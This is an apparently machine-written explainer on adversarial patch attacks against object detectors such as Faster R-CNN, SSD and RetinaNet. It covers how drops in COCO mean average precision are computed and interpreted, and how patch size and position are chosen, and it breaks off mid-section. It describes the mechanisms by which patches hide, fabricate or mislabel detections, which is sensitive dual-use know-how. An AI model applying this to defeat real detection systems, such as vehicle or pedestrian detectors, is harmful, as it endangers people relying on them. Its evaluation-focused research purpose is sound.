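# Untargeted adversarial patch attacks on object detectors, measured by the drop in COCO mean average precision

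## How object detectors work and what an adversarial patch changes

Object detection is the task of locating and classifying the objects in an image. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among the uses of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector. One way to attack a detector is with an adversarial patch, which replaces a bounded region of the image with pixels optimised to make the model err.

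A patch attack is untargeted if any wrong output counts as success. Researchers usually measure its effect on COCO, a public set of photographs in which people have marked objects from 80 classes. They run the detector on the photographs with and without the patch and report how far the mean average precision (mAP) falls. mAP is a single figure for how completely and accurately a detector finds the marked objects. It combines several kinds of error, so interpreting a drop takes some knowledge of how the detector turns pixels into a final list of boxes.

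### From pixels to a list of boxes

An object detector returns a list of detections, which may have a hundred entries or none. Each entry consists of a rectangle around a supposed object (the bounding box), a class label such as "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Image classification is much easier because a classifier returns one label for the whole image. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) attributes much of the extra difficulty of detection to not knowing in advance where the objects are, which means the detector has to process many candidate locations.

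The detector first passes the image through a backbone, a convolutional network usually pretrained to classify images. The backbone produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers coarser than the image, with each cell summarising a neighbourhood of pixels. Each cell of a feature map has several candidate boxes of preset sizes and shapes, called anchor boxes or anchors. For each anchor, the network computes a classification (how likely the box is to hold an object, or an object of each class) and a box regression (how to move and stretch the anchor to fit the object better).

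Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, write the regression as four numbers per anchor:

t_x = (x − x_a) / w_a,  t_y = (y − y_a) / h_a,  t_w = log(w / w_a),  t_h = log(h / h_a)

Here x, y, w and h are the centre, width and height of the predicted box, and the subscript a marks the anchor's values. For an anchor 128 pixels wide and centred at x = 200, outputs of t_x = 0.25 and t_w = 0.2 move the centre 32 pixels to the right and increase the width to about 156 pixels. A modest change in these small numbers visibly shifts the box.

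Several anchors near a dog usually produce boxes around that same dog. The last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes the duplicates. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Aerial Multi-Label Pedestrian Detection* (2018) describes it as eliminating extra boxes based on their scores and intersections. NMS usually keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box remaining until it has processed them all. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. NMS uses only the boxes' coordinates and scores, so it keeps two boxes on one dog if they overlap too little, and it may delete the lower-scoring of two boxes on two dogs standing close together.

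### Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. First, a small region proposal network slides a 3 × 3 window over the last feature map and considers nine anchors at each position, in three sizes and three shapes. For every anchor it outputs an objectness score (object or background) and the four box corrections. NMS removes boxes that overlap heavily with higher-scoring ones, and the best of the rest become proposals. The second stage, the earlier detector Fast R-CNN, pools the features inside each proposal, assigns a class and corrects the box again. A region that the first stage discards never reaches the second. Ren and colleagues tested how much this selection matters on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older dataset with 20 classes, while holding the second stage fixed. The mAP was 55.1% with the 100 best-scored proposals and 44.6% with 100 random, unscored ones, but 55.8%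 with 1,000 random ones. Damage to the objectness scores therefore lowers mAP most when the second stage accepts only a few proposals.

SSD, the "single shot" detector of Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), has no proposal stage. Its backbone produces six feature maps of decreasing size, and each map has its own anchors, called default boxes, with four or six at each cell. The finer maps detect small objects and the coarser ones large objects. For each default box, the network outputs one score per class and four offsets in a single pass, so it predicts label and position together and no later stage checks them. Spreading the boxes over several maps improves accuracy considerably. When Liu and colleagues used one map instead of six and kept the number of boxes roughly constant, mAP on VOC 2007 fell from 74.3% to 62.4%. SSD still detects small objects much less well than large ones. On unpatched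 COCO images, its larger version reached an average precision of 41.9 on large objects and 9.0 on small ones.

RetinaNet also makes one pass, but over a feature pyramid. In a feature pyramid the coarse maps, which carry more context, feed back down into the finer ones, so that even the finest level has some of that context to draw on. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, use five levels with nine anchors at each position. Two subnetworks with separate weights then do the classification and the box regression. What was new about RetinaNet was mostly its training. Of some 100,000 anchors in an image only a few lie on an object, and the tiny errors on all the easy background anchors add up until they drown out the rest. The focal loss shrinks the contribution of anchors that the network already classifies well:

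FL(p_t) = −(1 − p_t)^γ log(p_t)

where p_t is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With γ = 2, the value Lin and colleagues settled on, an anchor with p_t = 0.9 counts a hundred times less than it would under cross-entropy. The same network gained 2.9 points of COCO average precision from the change, from 31.1 to 34.0. A finished RetinaNet does not compute this loss when it runs on a picture, but an attacker who borrows the training loss to optimise a patch inherits it.

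The three papers also differ in how many boxes they start from and where they throw them away:

| | Faster R-CNN | SSD, 300 × 300 input | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate boxes per image | about 20,000 for a 1000 × 600 image | 8,732 | about 100,000 |
| First cut | NMS at IoU 0.7, then at most 300 proposals in the usual test setting | drop scores below 0.01 | drop scores below 0.05, keep at most 1,000 per pyramid level |
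| Last steps | second classification and box correction, then the final list | NMS at IoU 0.45 within each class, keep the top 200 | NMS at IoU 0.5 |

These are the published settings, and a software library may use different defaults. Anyone who repeats a patch test needs to know which settings were used, because the detector discards a box that scores even slightly below a score threshold.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini et al., 2026) classes SSD and RetinaNet as one-stage anchor-based detectors and Faster R-CNN as a two-stage anchor-based detector. All three are now old. Newer anchor-free designs, including DETR and other transformer-based detectors, predict objects without preset boxes.

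### The patch and the faint noise

Most early work on adversarial examples used noise instead of patches. The attacker adds a small number to every pixel, x′ = x + δ, and keeps each change under a limit ε so that the picture still looks the same. A patch attack obeys a different limit. It can be written

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where p holds the patch's pixels, m is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask nothing changes. Inside it the original image is gone, and the new pixels can take any colour. So the noise attacker has a whisper everywhere and the patch attacker has a shout in one place. The patch in the best-known detector experiments was 40 pixels square, which is less than 1% of a typical 500 × 375 PASCAL photograph.

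Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced adversarial patches for image classifiers in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They optimised one patch over many scenes, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it as a sticker and put it on a table, where the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, contrasts such patches, which are plainly visible and each work on any input, with attacks that try to keep the image looking like the original. A patch does not have to be conspicuous by definition, however, and Winter and colleagues list several that were designed to be inconspicuous.

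A patch hides whatever is underneath it, as a plain grey square would, so some of the drop in mean average precision in any patch test may come from the covering alone.

### Why the toaster patch failed on a detector

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the toaster patch into a scene with several objects and ran Faster R-CNN on it. The detector still found and labelled all the objects correctly. They attribute this to the number of decisions the detector makes. A classifier makes a single decision about the image, so a patch succeeds if it dominates the evidence for that decision. Faster R-CNN makes thousands of decisions about separate regions. Even if it did label the patch a toaster, that would add one box to the list and leave the others unchanged.

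They write that Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 regions for classification, but 20,000 is the number of anchors in the first stage, which scores each anchor only as object or background. With the usual test settings, at most 300 proposals reach the second stage, which assigns classes. Their argument still holds, because a few hundred class decisions are far more than one, and the detector also makes the object-or-background decisions.

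The demonstration is weak evidence, though, because it shows a single scene and gives no failure rate. The patch came from a different kind of network, so the number of decisions is not the only difference between the success and the failure. And if the detector in the picture was the PASCAL VOC model from the paper's main experiments, it had no toaster class to output.

Firmer support comes from *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, in which Huang, Gao and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN directly. Misleading only the classifier gave them unsatisfying results. They explain that spoiling some of the candidate boxes may achieve nothing if the detector then picks a fresh set, which fits the counting argument. Their stronger attack targeted the region proposals, classes and box corrections together.

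Detectors are vulnerable to patches made specifically to attack them, though not to patches made for something else. Liu and colleagues optimised a patch called DPatch against the detector's class and box outputs together. It reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN on VOC 2007 from 75.10% to 2.90%, according to their results table, though they report 0 for the same experiment in the running text. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) made a patch that suppressed virtually all detections by YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, without touching any of the objects.

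A patch can affect predictions for boxes it does not cover because the detector uses a wide area of the image to assess each region. In the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, the proposal network scores each anchor using a window about 228 pixels across, which is much wider than some objects. A patch anywhere in that window can change the score of an anchor it does not overlap. Competition between proposals probably adds to the effect. Maps in the DPatch paper show the detector's regions of interest spread over the image without the patch and crowded around the patch when it is present. If the list of proposals is short, a high-ranking region at the patch can push a real object off it.

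### The choices that define an attack

Patch attacks on the same detector can differ in their aim. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong output, such as a television detected where the patch is. In an untargeted attack, any error counts. Both kinds can sharply reduce mAP, so a drop in mAP alone does not show which kind of attack caused it. For example, the DPatch aimed at the class "tv" reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.98%, lower than the untargeted version did.

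Papers also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim, the detector under test. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the victim and observe its outputs or build the patch on a surrogate, another detector whose gradients are available, and hope that it also works on the victim. Winter and colleagues add a grey-box case for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. The labels papers use need checking. The DPatch abstract, for example, calls the method a black-box attack, but the patch that caused the fall to 2.90% was trained on the same detector it was tested against. Only the paper's separate transfer tests, where the patch comes from another detector or another dataset, match that label.

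A digital patch replaces pixels in the image file, while a printed patch has to work despite the effects of the printer, camera, lighting and viewing angle. Huang and colleagues argue that most digital attacks hardly carry over to the real world because they weren't designed for these conditions. Lee and Kolter tested both settings, using COCO image files for the digital evaluation and a webcam for a live test. COCO mAP is normally computed on image files, so it measures the effect of digital patches.

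Finally, the attacker can make a separate patch for each image or one universal patch for many. The attacker optimises a universal patch over many images and then applies it unchanged to images it was not trained on. An image-specific patch can exploit details particular to one image, and Winter and colleagues note that universal attacks are generally less effective.

The term "class-level" belongs to this last choice, and the literature uses it and related terms in more than one way. Huang and colleagues build one camouflage pattern to work on every instance of a category, such as every person, regardless of clothing or pose. They call this pattern universal and contrast it with "instance-level" patterns, which are made for one particular object. Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, use "class-level" to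 describe their evaluation. They measured the effect on Faster R-CNN separately for five COCO classes and found people the hardest to hide, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. They used faint noise over the whole image rather than a patch. Their ranking is also somewhat unstable. It holds as the noise grows stronger, but stop signs moved from last place to second when they counted the share of images with any surviving detection over successive rounds of optimisation.

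Teli and Oh also computed a separate noise pattern for each class and called that a targeted attack, meaning that they chose which objects to hide, but not what the detector should report instead. From here on, a class-level attack is one that uses a single patch meant to work on every instance of a class, or of all classes, instead of one patch per image. Per-class results are results broken down by category, whatever kind of patch produced them.

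### Four ways for the output to go wrong

A detector misses an object when every box on it scores too low or, in Faster R-CNN, when the first stage never proposes the region. Most patches against person detectors are designed to cause such misses. For example, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), YOLOv5 stops drawing boxes around people once they wear the patch.

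The opposite error is a confident box where there is no object. Winter and colleagues describe an attack called Daedalus that causes this error by exploiting NMS. It shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS has no duplicates to delete and the output fills up with false detections.

In the remaining two cases, the detector finds the object but gets its label or its box wrong. It may label a bicycle as a sofa, or it may give the right label but shift or resize the box so far that it no longer fits the object. Some attacks affect only the boxes.

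In practice, different kinds of error occur together. In one example from the DPatch paper, YOLO correctly detects a bicycle in the clean image. With the patch in the corner, the predicted box shrinks to a dot and the labels are "sofa" and "person", so YOLO misses the bicycle and adds detections that match no real object. Any mix of these errors counts as success for an untargeted attack, and mAP measures their combined effect in one number.

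## How COCO mean average precision is calculated and how an attack lowers it

To calculate COCO mAP, a program compares the detector's boxes with the annotated ones, computes an average precision (AP) for each class, and then averages over the classes. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) introduced the dataset in *Microsoft COCO* but put off discussing the metric until the evaluation server was ready, so in practice the evaluation code defines the metric. The steps below follow a near-verbatim copy of that code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software.

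### From a list of boxes to one number

For the class "dog" at an IoU threshold of 0.50, the code sorts the detector's "dog" boxes in each photograph by confidence and keeps at most the top 100. Starting with the most confident box, it considers the unmatched annotated dogs that the box overlaps with an IoU of at least 0.50, and matches the box to the one it overlaps most. Matched boxes are true positives. The rest are false positives, whether they lie on a cat, on empty grass or on a dog already matched to a more confident box. Any annotated dog left unmatched is a miss, or false negative.

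Boxes are matched to objects in order of confidence, so the best-fitting box isn't always the one matched. Suppose two boxes lie on one dog, a loose one with confidence 0.9 and IoU 0.55, and a tight one with confidence 0.8 and IoU 0.85. At a threshold of 0.50, the loose box is matched to the dog and the tight one becomes a false positive. At 0.60, the tight box is matched and the loose one becomes the false positive. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which presents a toolkit for diagnosing detection errors, describes a different rule, under which the box with the highest overlap is matched. An evaluation script that follows this description may give slightly different numbers from the COCO code.

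The COCO evaluation ignores regions marked as crowds. In photographs of dense crowds, the annotators outlined 10 to 15 people individually and marked the rest as a single crowd region. A patch that makes the detector miss people in that region, such as the back rows of a stadium, therefore doesn't lower mean average precision.

After the matching, the code pools the "dog" boxes from all the photographs and sorts them again by confidence. It goes down this long list and calculates two figures after every box:

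precision = TP / (TP + FP),  recall = TP / N

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives so far, and N is the number of annotated dogs in the whole test set, excluding crowd regions. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of dogs found so far. Recall never falls further down the list, but precision can rise or fall.

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The code first smooths the curve by replacing the precision at each recall with the best precision at that recall or any higher one:

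p_interp(r) = max p(r′) over all r′ ≥ r

It then reads off this interpolated precision at 101 recall values and takes the mean:

AP = (1/101) · Σ p_interp(r),  r = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1

At recall values the detector never reaches, the precision counts as 0. (Older PASCAL VOC results used 11 recall values instead of 101.)

The code does all this for each of the 80 classes c at each of the ten IoU thresholds t = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95. COCO mAP is the mean of the 800 results:

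mAP = (1/800) · Σ_c Σ_t AP(c, t)

*Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists this average as COCO's primary metric. It lists the version at the single threshold 0.50, usually written mAP50, as the PASCAL VOC metric. COCO's code prints the mean over classes as "Average Precision", so many papers write AP where others write mAP. According to Winter and colleagues, papers on attacks generally set the threshold at 0.5, so "mAP" with no stated threshold in such a paper is often mAP50.

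### A worked example

Suppose the test set contains four objects of one class and the detector returns five boxes for that class. Ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the first three boxes are correct, the fourth is false and the fifth is correct.

| Rank | Box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | correct | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.75 |
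| 4 | false | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | correct | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.00 |

The interpolated precision is 1.00 at the 76 recall values from 0 to 0.75 and 0.80 at the other 25. So AP = (76 × 1.00 + 25 × 0.80) / 101 = 96/101, or 0.950.

The next table gives the AP of this class after each of several kinds of damage that a patch in the photographs can cause. C stands for a correct box and F for a false one.

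| Effect of the patch | Ranked list | AP |
|---|---|---|
| none | C C C F C | 0.950 |
| removes the last two correct boxes and the false one | C C | 0.505 |
| adds a false box above all the others | F C C C F C | 0.729 |
| raises the existing false box to the top | F C C C C | 0.800 |
| adds false boxes below the last correct one | C C C F C F F F … | 0.950 |
| leaves two correct boxes and adds a false one above them | F C C | 0.337 |

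In the second row, every box the detector still reports is correct, but recall stops at 0.50, so precision is 1 at 51 of the 101 recall values and 0 at the rest. Missed objects therefore lower average precision even when all the remaining boxes are correct.

A false box ranked first lowers average precision even though the detector still finds all four objects. Every precision value now counts the extra mistake, so the sequence becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 4/6. The best precision available is 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75 and 0.667 after that, which gives an average precision of 0.729.

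In the fourth row, the patch neither adds nor removes a box. AP falls to 0.800 only because the false box now scores higher than the correct ones. AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values, so a patch that halved every score would leave AP unchanged unless some boxes then fell below the detector's score cut-off. But a user who acts only on detections scoring above 0.5 would still lose most of them.

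In the last row, the missing boxes and the extra false box together lower average precision by 0.614, less than the 0.667 sum of their separate drops (0.446 and 0.221). The false box does less damage when the detector also misses objects, because there is less area under the curve left to lose. Bolya and colleagues found the same problem in unattacked detectors. The share of the error attributed to false boxes on the background shrank considerably when they corrected those boxes earlier in the sequence of fixes. A statement such as "30 points of the drop come from misses and 10 from false detections" therefore depends on how the subtraction was done.

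### When false boxes cost nothing

Any number of false boxes ranked below the last correct one leave AP at 0.950. Recall has already reached its highest value, so the lower precision that follows doesn't change the maximum in the formula. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with ten objects, nine correct boxes and one false box. AP is 0.81 if the false box ranks first and 0.90 if it ranks last, which is the same AP as without the false box.

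They show that this matters in real models too. They study instance segmentation, where a model outlines each object instead of boxing it, but the metric is the same. When they ran one model with two methods of removing duplicates, on COCO's aeroplanes the method whose AP was one point higher produced three times as many false positives. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), which proposes a different metric, gives a more extreme example. In its test on COCO validation data, every correct detection had a confidence of 100% and every duplicate had 90%, and the output still received a perfect mAP.

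A patch could therefore add many low-confidence false detections to every image and hardly change mAP. The attack would still be a serious nuisance to a system that has to process every detection, though it would be harmless to one that ignores those with low confidence.

The COCO code applies the limit of 100 boxes separately to each class in each photograph and drops the least confident boxes first, so false boxes ranked below the last correct one cannot push a correct box out at this stage. But an earlier limit usually applies to all classes together. Dave, Dollár and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* that the usual policy is to rank all the detections in an image by confidence, whatever their class, and keep only the top ones. The documentation of Detectron2, a widely used detection library, likewise describes the default of 100 as a limit per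 image.

When all classes share one limit on the number of boxes per image, false boxes in one class can cause misses in another. For example, a patch might produce a hundred false "chair" boxes in a photograph, all with a confidence of about 0.4. If the correct chair boxes all score higher, the chair class's average precision doesn't fall. But the false boxes displace a correct "cup" box with a confidence of 0.3, so the cup counts as a miss.

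On clean photographs, the limit on detections per image has little effect on COCO mAP. When Dave and colleagues raised the limit from 100 to 300, mAP rose from 37.4 to 37.5, and raising it to 10,000 added nothing more. That result doesn't carry over to a patch that generates hundreds of false boxes, so a tester who suspects one should rerun the evaluation with a higher limit.

A comparison by Winter and colleagues partly shows how much each kind of error lowers mAP in practice. They tested TOG, a family of attacks with a separate version for each aim, on a YOLOv3 detector. These attacks added noise to the whole image rather than a patch, and the figures are mAP at IoU 0.5 on PASCAL VOC 2007. The detector scored 78.72% on clean images. Its score fell to 37.09% under the version that fabricates objects, 17.22% under the one that makes objects vanish, 20.53% and 16.44% under the two mislabelling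 versions, and 1.88% under the untargeted version. Fabrication lowered mAP the least, as the arithmetic would suggest, since a false box has to outrank correct ones before it reduces the score. But one family of attacks on one detector is weak evidence for a general ranking, and an attack designed to fabricate objects may well hide a few too.

### Wrong labels and displaced boxes

If the detector calls a bicycle a sofa, the bicycle class loses a true positive and the sofa class gains a false positive, so one mistake can lower the average precision of both classes. When defining their error types, Bolya and colleagues likewise note that a wrong label or a badly placed box can produce both a false positive and a false negative.

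Suppose both classes start with the ranking from the worked example, so each has an AP of 0.950. The patch changes the label of one of the three top-ranked bicycles to "sofa", with higher confidence than any real sofa. The bicycle list becomes C C F C, still with four objects to find, and its AP falls to 0.691. The sofa list becomes F C C C F C, and its AP falls to 0.729. The mean of the two classes drops from 0.950 to 0.710. If the patch had hidden the bicycle instead, the mean would have dropped to 0.821. Mislabeling lowers the mean further here because the false "sofa" box ranks above the real sofas. If it ranked below all of them, it would do no more harm than a miss.

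A patch can change an object's top label without removing the correct detection. Many detectors report every class whose score passes a threshold, so they can label the same bicycle "sofa" with a score of 0.6 and "bicycle" with 0.3. Jena and colleagues point out that ordinary non-maximum suppression doesn't remove such double entries, because it treats each class separately. If the patch only swaps the order of the two labels, the bicycle still counts as found, and AP for the bicycle class falls only to the extent that false "bicycle" boxes now score higher than the correct one. mAP may therefore fall very little, even though the top label is clearly wrong.

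Changing the labels a detector assigns can lower mAP sharply. EBAD is an attack that adds noise to the whole image to make a detector mislabel objects. In tests by Winter and colleagues, the version built on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN by 72.5% of its clean value. When they merged all classes into one, so that only the position of a box mattered, average precision fell by only 21.3%. The detector still boxed most of the objects but mislabelled many of them.

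A displaced box can affect mAP50 and COCO mAP differently. If a box has an IoU of 0.62 with its object, it counts as a correct detection at the thresholds 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, but as a false positive at the seven from 0.65 to 0.95. At those seven thresholds, the object also counts as missed unless another box matches it.

If the patch displaces the third correct box in the worked example in this way, and the other correct boxes pass at every threshold, AP stays at 0.950 at the three lowest thresholds. At the other seven, the list becomes C C F F C and AP falls to 0.653. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.743, so this class has lost 21 points of COCO AP, although its AP at the threshold used for mAP50 is unchanged.

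A box 100 pixels wide has to shift sideways by 23 or 24 pixels before its IoU falls to 0.62, which is a noticeable error. It could shift by 33 pixels and still pass at the 0.50 threshold, but the strictest threshold, 0.95, allows a shift of less than 3 pixels. A test that reports only mAP50 will therefore miss much of the effect of attacks on box positions, such as ShiftAttack, which raises the confidence of badly fitting predictions so that they replace better ones.

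### Why hiding every person barely moves mAP

People are by far the most common objects in COCO. Lin and colleagues report in the dataset paper that the 2014 training and validation images contain nearly 270,000 outlined people among 886,000 objects, or about 30%. Mean average precision weights all 80 classes equally, so "person" has a weight of 1.25%.

Consider a detector with a COCO mAP of 40 and an AP of 56 for people. A patch that hides every person, and does nothing else, lowers the person AP to 0. Because mAP is the average over COCO's 80 classes, it falls by only 56/80, or 0.7 points, to 39.3. No patch can lower mAP by more than 100/80, or 1.25 points, through a single class. A test of a patch against person detection should therefore report the AP for people, because even a patch that hides everyone barely changes the mAP over all classes.

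Mean average precision weights all classes equally, so a single object counts for more in a smaller class. The 79 classes other than person share about 616,000 objects, or about 7,800 each. Missing one object from a class of that average size lowers the score roughly 35 times as much as missing one person.

False boxes are also most costly in rare classes. Suppose a detector finds all G objects of a class, and the patch adds F false boxes above them in the ranking. After k correct boxes, the precision is k/(F + k), which keeps rising until k = G. The interpolation carries this last and highest value back over the whole curve, so

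AP = G / (G + F)

A thousand high-confidence false boxes reduce a class's AP from 1 to 0.91 if the class has 10,000 objects, and to 0.09 if it has 100. So a patch that the detector mistakes for a rare object, once in each photograph, can reduce that class's AP almost to zero without hiding anything. This lowers mAP by at most 1.25 points unless the AP of other classes falls too.

A DPatch aimed at the class "tv" lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 by 74 points. Because mAP averages over 20 classes there, "tv" can account for at most 5 of those points. At least 69 came from the other 19 classes, so false "tv" boxes alone cannot explain the drop. The detector must also have missed, mislabelled or badly boxed objects from those classes, or added confident false boxes for them.

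The average leaves out classes that have no annotated objects. The evaluation code marks their precision as −1 and skips these entries when it takes the mean. This makes no difference on the full validation set, but many patch tests use only a few hundred images, and some rare classes may then have no objects. In that case, the mean covers fewer than 80 classes, and false boxes in the missing classes do not lower it. The clean and patched figures from such a test are comparable with each other if they come from the same images, but they are not directly comparable with a published mAP on the full set.

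### Absolute and relative drop

The absolute drop is the clean mAP minus the mAP with the patch, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by the clean mAP:

absolute drop = mAP_clean − mAP_patch

relative drop = (mAP_clean − mAP_patch) / mAP_clean × 100%

The untargeted DPatch lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10% to 2.90%, an absolute drop of 72.2 points and a relative drop of 96.1%. The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. If one detector falls from 60 to 30 and another from 30 to 10, the first loses more points (30 against 20) but the second loses a larger share of its mAP (67% against 50%). Because a weak detector has fewer points to lose, relative drops are usually fairer for comparing detectors of unequal quality, though they exaggerate small changes when the clean mAP is very low.

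Both kinds of drop also depend on the IoU thresholds. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attacked a YOLOv5 detector that finds ships in radar images. Their patch darkens the pixels beneath it instead of replacing them, so it isn't strictly a patch, but they report both metrics for it and for several ordinary patches on the same detector. The drops below are calculated from their figures.

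| Attack | mAP50, from 97.9 | Drop | mAP over ten thresholds, from 69.1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch | 90.4 | 7.5 points, 7.7% | 65.8 | 3.3 points, 4.8% |
| AdvPatch | 64.0 | 33.9 points, 34.6% | 48.8 | 20.3 points, 29.4% |
| Darkening patch | 37.2 | 60.7 points, 62.0% | 16.2 | 52.9 points, 76.6% |

All three attacks lower mAP50 by more points than the average over ten thresholds, because mAP50 starts higher. In percentage terms, the darkening patch lowers the ten-threshold average more, which fits a patch that displaces boxes as well as hiding ships. The other two patches lower mAP50 by the larger percentage, perhaps because they mostly removed detections that already fitted loosely and so counted for little at the strict thresholds. This is a guess from the totals, and confirming it would require checking the individual boxes.

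The two kinds of drop are easy to confuse. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues write that their patch reduced the two metrics by 26.8% and 32.6% more than AdvPatch, the second-best attack, but these numbers are differences in percentage points (64.0 − 37.2 and 48.8 − 16.2). When a paper gives a drop with a percent sign, the quickest way to check which kind it is is to recalculate it from the clean and patched mAP. If the paper doesn't report the clean mAP, the reader can't convert one kind of drop into the other.

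## Choosing the patch's size, position and the objects it must affect

A tester can reduce almost any detector's mAP to nearly nothing by making the patch big enough. When Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) covered whole signs with a patch in *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on photographed traffic signs, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell to 0.3%. Because the signs were completely hidden, we can learn little about the patch's pattern from that result. A drop in mAP becomes informative once the tester has limited how large the patch may be, where it may lie, and how many images and objects it has to work on. The tester should fix these limits before optimising the patch, because otherwise it is too easy to loosen them until the drop looks impressive.

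### Size

Papers give a patch's size in pixels, as a share of the image, as a share of the object or in physical units, and none of these measures determines the others. A size in pixels means little without the size of the image and the stage at which the tester pasted the patch. For example, Faster R-CNN in its published settings enlarges a 500 × 375 photograph until its shorter side is 600 pixels, so a 40-pixel square patch pasted beforehand is 64 pixels wide when it reaches the network. The smaller version of SSD resizes the same photograph to 300 × 300 pixels, which makes the patch 24 pixels wide and 32 high. If the tester pastes the patch after the resizing, both networks receive it at the full 40 pixels.

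Liu and colleagues compared square DPatches of 20, 40 and 80 pixels against Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC 2007. All three were targeted patches, each trained for 200,000 iterations to be detected as a cow. The mAP fell from 75.10% to 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29% respectively. The largest patch had 16 times the area of the smallest but lowered mAP by only another 0.09 points, though Liu and colleagues conclude that larger patches do more damage. In some classes, AP didn't fall steadily as the patch grew. For plants, it went from 0.40% to 0.61% and then to 0.33%.

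The series is flat because the smallest patch had already removed 99.5% of the clean mAP, so the larger ones had almost nothing left to remove. The weaker patches in the same paper would have been a better test of size. After the same number of iterations, the DPatch aimed at "bike" left an mAP of about 25%, and the one aimed at "boat" left 33.50%. Changing the target class thus changed the mAP by more than 30 points, far more than changing the size did in the range tested.

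Results varied much more steeply for patches worn by people. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) optimised T-shirt patches against YOLOv3-tiny, a small one-stage detector, and tested them digitally on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. They scaled each patch relative to the person's bounding box.

| Scale of the patch | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP with the patch | 58.98% | 37.20% | 15.44% | 6.54% |

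They used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as the correct answers, so the clean score is 100% by construction and even the smallest patch lowers it by 41 points. The next two increases in patch size lower it by about 22 points each and the last by only 9, which suggests that the score in this series was also approaching its minimum.

The two kinds of patch also work differently. A DPatch acts from the corner of the image by drawing the detector's regions of interest towards itself, and once it does that reliably, extra area adds little. A patch on a person has to affect the detection of that person, and enlarging it both hides more of the body and leaves room for more pattern. Guesmi and colleagues attribute the trend to the larger covered area. Separating the effect of hiding the body from that of the added pattern would require testing a plain control patch at every size.

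The last two figures in the series, 15.44% and 6.54%, also appear in another experiment in the paper, as the results for the same detector with and without simulated creases and other distortions of the patch. If the figure for scale 0.5 came from a distorted patch, the difference between the results at scales 0.5 and 0.6 is not due to size alone.

Hingun and colleagues specify patch sizes in inches, using the standard dimensions of each type of sign. They put one 10 × 10 inch patch, one 10 × 20 inch patch or two 10 × 20 inch patches on each sign. These reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 72.9% to 59.4%, 46.5% and 18.2% respectively. Each doubling of the patch area roughly doubled the drop, from 13.5 to 26.4 to 54.7 points. DINO, a transformer-based detector, lost less, but its drop also roughly doubled each time (7.8, 15.6 and 28.7 points). The drop for Faster R-CNN can't double again,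 because it would exceed the detector's mAP without a patch.

The share of the object that the patch covers seems to matter more than the patch's absolute size. In a version of the benchmark that groups signs by shape and size, the 10 × 10 inch patch covers about 23% of a small rectangular sign, 9% of a medium one and 6% of a large one. Against Faster R-CNN, the attack succeeded on 62.0%, 34.0% and 10.2% of these signs, respectively. The three groups also differ in other ways, so size may not explain the whole difference.

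A tester can also fix the success rate and measure the patch size. In *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021) enlarged the patches of several earlier attacks until each attack succeeded at least 95% of the time, then averaged the patch's area as a share of the object's area. This avoids the floor that made the DPatch series uninformative. They found that attacks succeeded with smaller patches on one-stage detectors than on two-stage ones, but they tested only on large, unobstructed objects that every detector found in the clean image.

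### Position

Zhu and colleagues give the upper-left corner of the image and the centre of the object as typical patch positions in earlier attacks. These make for very different tests. If every object has a patch on it, a photograph of ten people contains ten patches, each hiding part of a person, and the total patch area grows with the number of objects. A single patch in the corner has the same area however many objects there are. If it touches none of them, it can only affect detection through the detector's use of the objects' surroundings.

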